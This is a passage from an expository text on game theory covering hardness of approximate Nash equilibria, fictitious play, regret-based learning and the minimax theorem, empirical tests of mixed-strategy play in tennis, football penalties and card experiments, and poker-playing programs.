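The proof encodes such a network of players as a two-player game. Each of the two players picks a block of the network and chooses strategies for everyone in it. In earlier constructions the blocks were the same size, so two small blocks rarely shared connections and the payoffs hardly depended on the network. Golowich gives one player a few large blocks and the other many small ones, so that every large block shares a few connections with every small one. To keep the game small, the player with large blocks can choose only from a limited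 set of strategy combinations for each block.

Two weeks after Golowich's paper, OpenAI proved PCP for PPAD, so Golowich's result now depends only on ETH for PPAD. That conjecture is modelled on the original exponential time hypothesis, which Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted in October. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that this doesn't directly contradict ETH for PPAD, whose wording allows for savings as small as those of the new algorithm. Still, there is less reason to be confident in ETH for PPAD than there was in September.

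These results do not rule out fast algorithms with a larger ε. For two players, ε = ½ takes three steps. Row picks any strategy, Column picks a best response to it, and Row picks a best response to Column's choice. Row then plays each of its two strategies half the time. Each player is playing a best response in at least half of the cases, so neither can gain more than ½ by switching. Better methods lowered ε to 0.3393 in 2008, 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in October 2026, which is still nearly a third of the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs.

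As the number of players grows, the known guarantees get worse and approach 1, which any profile achieves. Deng and colleagues proved that if ETH for PPAD holds, this is unavoidable, because for every ε below 1 there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in every game.

The construction starts from a hard-to-solve game with few players and produces one with more players. Each player in the new game names a sequence of strategy profiles from the original. The scoring rules keep the average payoff close to 0 whatever the players do. But unless the players' choices point to an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each of them could earn close to 1 by switching to the best-scoring sequence. Even a poor approximate equilibrium of the new game therefore gives a good approximate equilibrium of the original.

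### Fictitious play

Players might learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly instead of calculating it. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the opponent's mixed strategy matches the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, and plays a best response to it. Suppose both players in matching pennies start with heads and repeat their last choice when heads and tails are equally good.

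| Rounds | Row | Column | Row's heads so far | Column's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–7 | tails | tails | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8–13 | tails | heads | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 14–21 | heads | heads | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 22–31 | heads | tails | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 |

After round 1, Column sees that Row has shown only heads and switches to tails. Row keeps showing heads until Column has shown tails more often than heads, then switches too. The players move through the four cells, repeating the cycle that first made the game seem insoluble. After the first round, each stay in a cell is two rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a shrinking share of all rounds played, and both players' frequencies of heads approach ½. But their choices become no less predictable, and someone who noticed the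 pattern could win nearly every round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game. They need not settle on one of them. A game from Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows why:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

Row guarantees the value, ¼, by playing top with any probability from ¼ to ¾. While Row's frequency of top is strictly inside this range, Column plays right, which pays the same against either row, so Row keeps playing the same row until the frequency leaves the range. Column then exploits the imbalance until Row switches, and the frequency moves back across the range to the other side. Moon proved that in games of this kind, Row's frequencies do not converge under any tie-breaking rule.

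We can measure progress with the duality gap, which is the most Row could earn against Column's frequencies minus the least Column could hold Row to against Row's. It is zero exactly when both players' frequencies are optimal. In matching pennies, the gap is 8/13 after 13 rounds and 12/31 after 31, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof gives a much weaker bound, which is only t^(−1/18) when each player has ten strategies.

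Daskalakis and Qinxiang Pan found examples with much slower convergence in 2014, but these assumed that ties were broken in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture without that assumption. In its counterexample, each player has ten strategies, no ties occur after the first round, and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock, paper, scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting conditions. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, the highest total that any one strategy would have earned grows in proportion to √t, and dividing this by t gives Karlin's rate, t^(−1/2). In Wang's game, the players move from one copy to the next in phases. Phase k lasts about k² rounds and raises the highest total by about k, as if play had started afresh. After k phases, about k³ rounds have passed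 and the highest total is about k², so the total divided by the number of rounds is about 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/k) for any whole number k from 2 upwards. Their construction, which they checked in Lean, starts from rock, paper, scissors and repeatedly places the current game inside a larger one, with extra strategies that reset play in the smaller game whenever it has made some progress. The game for a given k has (k + 1)² − 5 strategies for each player. With 76 strategies, the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap eventually takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate. It is still unknown which games have Karlin's rate.

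### How low regret proves the minimax theorem

Fictitious play has a more basic weakness, which is that it is predictable. An opponent who knows that Row uses it can win every round of matching pennies, although the better of always showing heads and always showing tails would at least have broken even against the same moves. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always playing the best single strategy. A player has to randomise to keep regret low against every opponent.

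One way to do this is to favour strategies that have done well without always playing the one that has done best. Suppose Row has N strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Row gives each strategy a weight of e^(ηS), where S is the total payoff it would have earned if Row had played it in every round so far, and η is a small positive number. Row then plays each strategy with probability proportional to its weight.

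The sum of the weights starts at N. In a round where Row's expected payoff is g, the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8). After T rounds, it is therefore at most N × e^(ηG + η²T/8), where G is Row's total expected payoff. The sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best single strategy, e^(ηB), where B is what that strategy would have earned. Taking logarithms gives

B − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

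With the best choice of η, the right side is √(T ln N / 2), so regret per round is at most √(ln N / (2T)). With 1,000 strategies, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 35,000 rounds, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose both players use this method in a zero-sum game. Let e be Row's average payoff, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the players' mixed strategies over all rounds, and let δ be the larger of their regrets per round.

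1. No fixed strategy would have earned Row more than e + δ on average. Because payoffs are linear, what a fixed strategy would have earned is its payoff against ȳ. So ȳ holds Row to at most e + δ, and the minimax value is at most e + δ.
2. By the same argument for Column, x̄ guarantees Row at least e − δ, so the maximin value is at least e − δ.
3. The minimax value therefore exceeds the maximin value by at most 2δ. Since δ approaches zero as the players continue, the two values are equal.

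This argument proves von Neumann's theorem without fixed points or separating planes. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published a similar proof in 1999. The argument also gives a practical algorithm, since x̄ and ȳ are within 2δ of optimal. The strongest poker programs rely on related methods.

### Why learning may not lead to a Nash equilibrium

In general games, low regret has weaker consequences. The long-run frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. This condition is loose enough to allow dominated strategies. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Showing either side is free, but each player also has the option of paying 0.1 to show heads. If both pay to show heads in odd rounds and show tails for free in even rounds, each averages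 0.95. Always showing the same side would have earned at most ½, so neither player has any regret, even though paying to show heads is dominated by showing heads for free.

A stricter kind of regret would detect this. It compares what players earned with what they would have earned if, every time they used one particular strategy, they had used another instead. If every player keeps this regret low, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, but they may still be far from any Nash equilibrium.

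Fictitious play can fail to converge at all. Lloyd Shapley gave a famous example in 1963:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match Column's number, and Column wants to be one ahead of Row, with 1 following 3. Each earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both choose each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose instead that both start with 1 and then play the best reply to the other's past choices, repeating their last choice when there is a tie. They cycle through the six cells in which someone earns 1, staying in successive cells for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds, and so on.

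Each run here is eventually almost 50% longer than the last, whereas in matching pennies it was only two rounds longer. The latest run therefore always makes up about a third of the history, and the frequencies keep swinging. After the run of 98, Row has chosen 2 in 62% of all rounds. Together the players earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium, because they avoid the cells where both get nothing.

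Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in a large class, called uncoupled rules, leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Under these rules, players adjust their strategies smoothly, using their own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour but not the other players' payoffs.

Matching pennies suggests why. Suppose Column shows heads half the time, so Row is indifferent. By the indifference rule, Row's equilibrium probability depends only on Column's payoffs, which Row's learning rule does not use. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 could be Row's equilibrium probability, given suitable payoffs for Column. A rule that stays still at every equilibrium must therefore leave Row's probability unchanged, even if it is far from ½. The same is true with the players exchanged. Near the equilibrium, such a rule cannot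 move the players closer from every direction. Hart and Mas-Colell completed the argument with a three-player game in which any such rule that moves the players closer in one direction moves them away in another.

Random experiments can get around this result. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who remember the last two rounds can find a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Satisfied players keep their strategies, while the others choose at random. This blind search can take an extremely long time when there are many players.

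No learning rule can avoid the delay in every game. Deng and colleagues cite a result by Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein about games with many players, each of whom has two strategies and knows only their own payoffs. To reach even an approximate equilibrium that satisfies most of them, the players may have to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with their number. Unlike the results based on PPAD, this one depends on no unproved conjecture, and it applies however quickly the players can calculate.

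## How people and poker programs play

Few people calculate an equilibrium before they play, but practice might teach them to behave as if they had. Two-player zero-sum games are the best test of this, because maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same in them. Researchers have tested professional tennis players and footballers, as well as students playing cards for small change. Designers of poker programs, by contrast, set out to compute equilibrium strategies.

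### Two predictions

When a game can only be won or lost, a player's expected payoff is the probability of winning. By the indifference rule, every pure strategy a player uses in equilibrium should therefore win equally often. We can check this without knowing the payoff matrix. The opponent's mixture makes the win rates equal, so a tennis server's win rates on serves to the left and right show whether the receiver is mixing correctly.

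Choices should also be unpredictable from one round to the next. Suppose Row and Column play the same game T times, and only one mixed strategy guarantees Row the value v in each round. If Row departs from that strategy after some sequence of earlier rounds, Column has a reply that holds Row below v in the next round. By using this reply whenever the sequence occurs and an optimal strategy otherwise, Column can hold Row's total below Tv. To play optimally, Row must therefore use the same probabilities in every round, regardless of what happened before. In matching pennies, a Row who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but Column can win every round after noticing the pattern.

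Chance alone makes observed success rates differ a little, so researchers use statistical tests. A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis about 5% of the time, so about two players in 40 should fail each test even if the theory is correct.

### A penalty kick as a two-by-two game

A penalty in football takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal. This is too fast for a goalkeeper to see where the ball is going and then move, so the two players in effect choose simultaneously. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000. He distinguished each kicker's natural side, which for a right-footed kicker is the goalkeeper's right, from the weaker side, and counted the few kicks to the centre as natural. The kickers scored the following percentages:

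| | Goalkeeper: weaker side | Goalkeeper: natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: weaker side** | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| **Kicker: natural side** | 92.91 | 69.92 |

Let g be the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side. The kicker scores 94.97 − 36.67g percent of the time by kicking to the weaker side and 69.92 + 22.99g percent by kicking to the natural side. These are equal when g is 0.42. Now let k be the probability that the kicker chooses the weaker side. The kicker scores 92.91 − 34.61k percent of the time if the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side and 69.92 + 25.05k percent if the goalkeeper dives to the natural side. These are equal when k is 0.385. In equilibrium, 79.6% of penalties go in.

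The real frequencies were very close. Goalkeepers dived to the weaker side 42.3% of the time, and kickers aimed there 40.0% of the time. A goalkeeper who knew the kickers' average frequency and responded perfectly would have lowered the scoring rate by only half a percentage point.

### O'Neill's card game

A group's average play can be close to equilibrium even when its individual members play poorly. In 1987, Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each plays one card. The first player wins if both play jokers or if they play two different number cards, counting the ace as a number. Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, each player plays the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. As in matching pennies, attitudes to risk don't matter because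 there are only two outcomes.

Twenty-five pairs of students each played 105 rounds, and the winner of each round received five cents. On average, the first players used the joker 36% of the time and the second players 43%, both close to the theory's prediction. Individual frequencies varied much more, from 16% to 72%. The opponent of the player at 72% won 83% of rounds with the joker and 21% with other cards, but played the joker only a third of the time.

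Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined O'Neill's data and found less support for the theory than he had. Players' choices depended strongly on earlier rounds, and several players responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this as evidence that players did not expect their opponents to play minimax strategies. They also found no sign that play moved towards the equilibrium with experience, although players had only 105 rounds in which to learn.

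### Tennis serves and penalties

Professional athletes have had years to learn. Walker and Wooders modelled each point in tennis as a game in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which. The chances of winning depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so every match contains four games of this kind. They argued that a player should treat each point as if it were the only one, whatever the score.

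They studied 3,026 first serves in ten important tennis matches, which gave them 40 separate games. The servers won 64% of points after serving to the left and 65% after serving to the right. The test rejected equal success rates in only one of the 40 games, while the theory predicts two rejections. But the servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random. Psychologists have found that people trying to produce random sequences also tend to avoid repeating themselves.

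Penalties are harder to test because most players take few of them and face a different goalkeeper each time. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose worked out which predictions still hold when the results of different kickers are combined. One is that kickers aim at the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. This was true of the 459 penalties they studied, from three years of French and Italian league football. It was also true in Palacios-Huerta's data, where 7.5% of kicks went to the centre and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7% of the time.

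Palacios-Huerta individually tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who each had at least 30 penalties in his data. He rejected equal success rates for three of the 42 players and independence for two, when the theory predicts about two rejections in each case. He described this as the first support for both predictions outside the laboratory.

Independence may be easier to achieve in penalties than in tennis, because a player rarely takes more than 20 a season and may not remember the last few. Palacios-Huerta considered this possibility, but he also found no dependence in penalty shootouts, where kicks follow one another quickly. His samples are small, however, and in a random sequence of 40 kicks, the correlation between one kick and the next typically differs from zero by about 0.16 by chance, so a mild habit of switching sides would be undetectable in any one player. Combining all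 42 players makes such a habit easier to detect, but the test treats each player's penalties as repetitions of a single game, even though the players faced many different opponents.

### Could the tests have failed?

A test's power is the probability that it will reject a false theory. If a test does not reject a theory, that is good evidence for the theory only if the test has high power. Walker and Wooders (2001) illustrated power with a game in which the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time. If receivers guess left only half the time, the server wins 68.5% of points by serving left and 61% by serving right. With 40 games, their test would detect this difference 58% of the time. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reports that if receivers guess left 60% of the time, the server's rates are 66.4% and 63.4%, and the same test would detect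 the difference only 8.5% of the time. The 2001 result therefore rules out large mistakes by receivers but not moderate ones.

Gauriot and colleagues repeated the study with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded between 2005 and 2009 by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. They included every match that used the system. This answers another objection to the 2001 study, which was that it had chosen long matches, and a match may be long because both players are mixing well. They also needed a new test, because when there are thousands of games with few serves in each, the old one rejects the theory even when it is true. In simulations, the new test had an 85% chance of detecting receivers who guess left 65% of the time instead of two-thirds, a difference that changes the server's success rates by less than one percentage point.

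Even with this much power, the test did not reject equal success rates for men. The table shows the percentage of players or games in each study that failed each test at the 5% level. If the theory is right, every figure should be close to 5%.

| | Equal success rates | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's 50 card players | 20% | 30% |
| Tennis, 40 games from ten matches | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Penalties, 42 players | 7.1% | 4.8% |
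| Men's first serves, 7,198 games | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Women's results fit the theory slightly less well than men's. The new test involves a random draw, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success rates for women's first serves in 45% of the runs, compared with 0.01% for men's. The poor fit came from serves to lower-ranked receivers. When the receiver ranked in the top half of the women in the sample, the test was not close to rejecting the theory. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who receive badly lose too many points against faster serves to reach the major tournaments, while women who receive badly can make up for it later in the rally.

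Both men and women changed direction too often. If a player serves right half the time overall, a serve to the right is followed by another serve to the right 42% of the time for men and 34% for women. This habit was weaker among higher-ranked men, but rank made no difference among women.

The habit does servers little harm unless the receiver notices it. In Walker and Wooders's example, the server should serve left 53% of the time and wins 65% of points. If the previous serve shifts that probability by eight percentage points, a receiver who responds perfectly lowers the server's success rate to about 64% or 63%, depending on the direction of the shift. A receiver would need to watch hundreds of serves to be sure of the pattern, which may be why top players still have the habit.

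### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Left and right serves can have equal success rates over a whole match but different rates at particular moments. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by letting the chances of success depend on the score and on where the server had aimed before. They also included serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option. They rejected equal success rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

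They then calculated each server's best response. Nadal's probability of winning a service game against Djokovic rose from 71% to 91.5%, partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of them.

The 91.5% figure depends on the assumption that Djokovic would not react. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategy to players, because it is a pure strategy that a receiver would eventually learn. They also had to estimate many probabilities from a few hundred service games per pair of players, and a best response to such estimates tends to exploit estimation errors as well as real weaknesses. They allowed for this uncertainty and still found significant gains. Their results are compatible with those of Gauriot and colleagues, whose test would miss differences that cancel out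 over a match.

Anderson and colleagues also dispute that excessive switching is a mistake. If repeating a serve makes it more accurate or easier to return, then each serve changes the payoffs for later serves. The argument for independence relies on every round being the same, so here even equilibrium play can depend on past serves.

### Do professionals keep their skill in the laboratory?

If athletes learn to mix in their sport, they might also mix in an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij brought professional footballers into the laboratory to play O'Neill's game and a two-by-two game based on penalties. They reported in 2008 that the footballers used almost exactly the equilibrium proportions, and that their choices were independent from round to round.

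John Wooders re-examined the data in 2010 and disagreed. Footballers who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second, as if they were correcting their totals. If their choices had been independent, those in the first half would not have affected those in the second. By this standard, the students in the same study played closer to the theory than the professionals did.

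Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tried to reproduce the original result with other professionals. They tested students, bridge professionals, 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 32 people from three American football clubs, almost all of them professional players. Most played 150 rounds of O'Neill's game or a two-by-two game. Students played for 25 cents a round and poker players for a dollar.

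No group came close to the equilibrium, and the poker players did no better than the students. Some of the poker players faced a computer and were told beforehand that it would exploit any departure from correct play, but this did not help. When the researchers later asked the footballers what the game reminded them of, none mentioned penalties without prompting, and many saw little connection even when asked about them directly. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the professionals probably could not transfer their skill to an unfamiliar setting.

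Poker players may still mix their actions well when playing poker. Levitt and colleagues cite a study of thousands of decisions in online two-player poker, in which players who varied their play earned about the same from each action.

### Exploitability and two-player poker

Designers measure a two-player poker program by its exploitability, which is the average amount a perfect opponent who knew the program's strategy could win from it, beyond the value of the game. In matching pennies, the strategy of showing heads 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4 of a penny per round. An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero. The duality gap, which measured the progress of fictitious play, is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

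Poker players take turns as dealer, so any advantage of position cancels out. A program that plays an optimal strategy in both positions therefore cannot lose on average against anyone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls this arguably the most appealing property of optimal strategies. The designer can ignore who the opponent will be, but the program is not designed to exploit a weak player's habits.

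In January 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Their program's exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, was 0.000986 of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). With a big blind of £10, that is about a penny per hand.

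"Essentially" meant that a lifetime of play against the program, even by a perfect opponent, would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that its strategy was imperfect. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.00064 of a big blind per hand. A perfect opponent's expected profit is only about one and a half times that, which is too small to distinguish from luck at that confidence level.

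The method extends the low-regret argument that proves the minimax theorem. The program plays against itself and keeps a separate record of regret for every situation where a player might have to act. It then favours the actions that, by this record, would have most improved its past results. If regret is low in every situation, it is low for the whole strategy, so the argument applies.

No-limit hold'em allows too many bet sizes for this calculation to be carried out in full. Designers instead solved a smaller game, with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together, and applied the solution to the real one. In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Bowling showed that some leading programs built this way could lose over three big blinds per hand to a suitable opponent, four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Opponents in competitions had not found these weaknesses, so a good record against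 them was little evidence of how exploitable a program was.

DeepStack, which Schmid helped to develop, instead recalculates its strategy during each hand. It looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of the positions beyond that. It was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, in two-player matches reported in 2017.

### Six players without a guarantee

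Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. It learned by playing against copies of itself, using methods similar to those used for two-player poker.

The theorems guarantee much less in zero-sum games with more than two players. An equilibrium strategy can lose if the others cooperate or play differently, and low regret need not lead to an equilibrium. Schmid considers it unclear what strategy a designer should aim for in games with several players. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its results against those professionals, who were not allowed to collude. By contrast, the limit hold'em program's bound of 0.000986 holds against every possible opponent.

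By 2025, professional poker players routinely studied with commercial programs called solvers. The user chooses the possible bet sizes and each player's likely hands in a two-player situation, and the solver calculates near-equilibrium strategies. These strategies are close to optimal only for the simplified game the user described.
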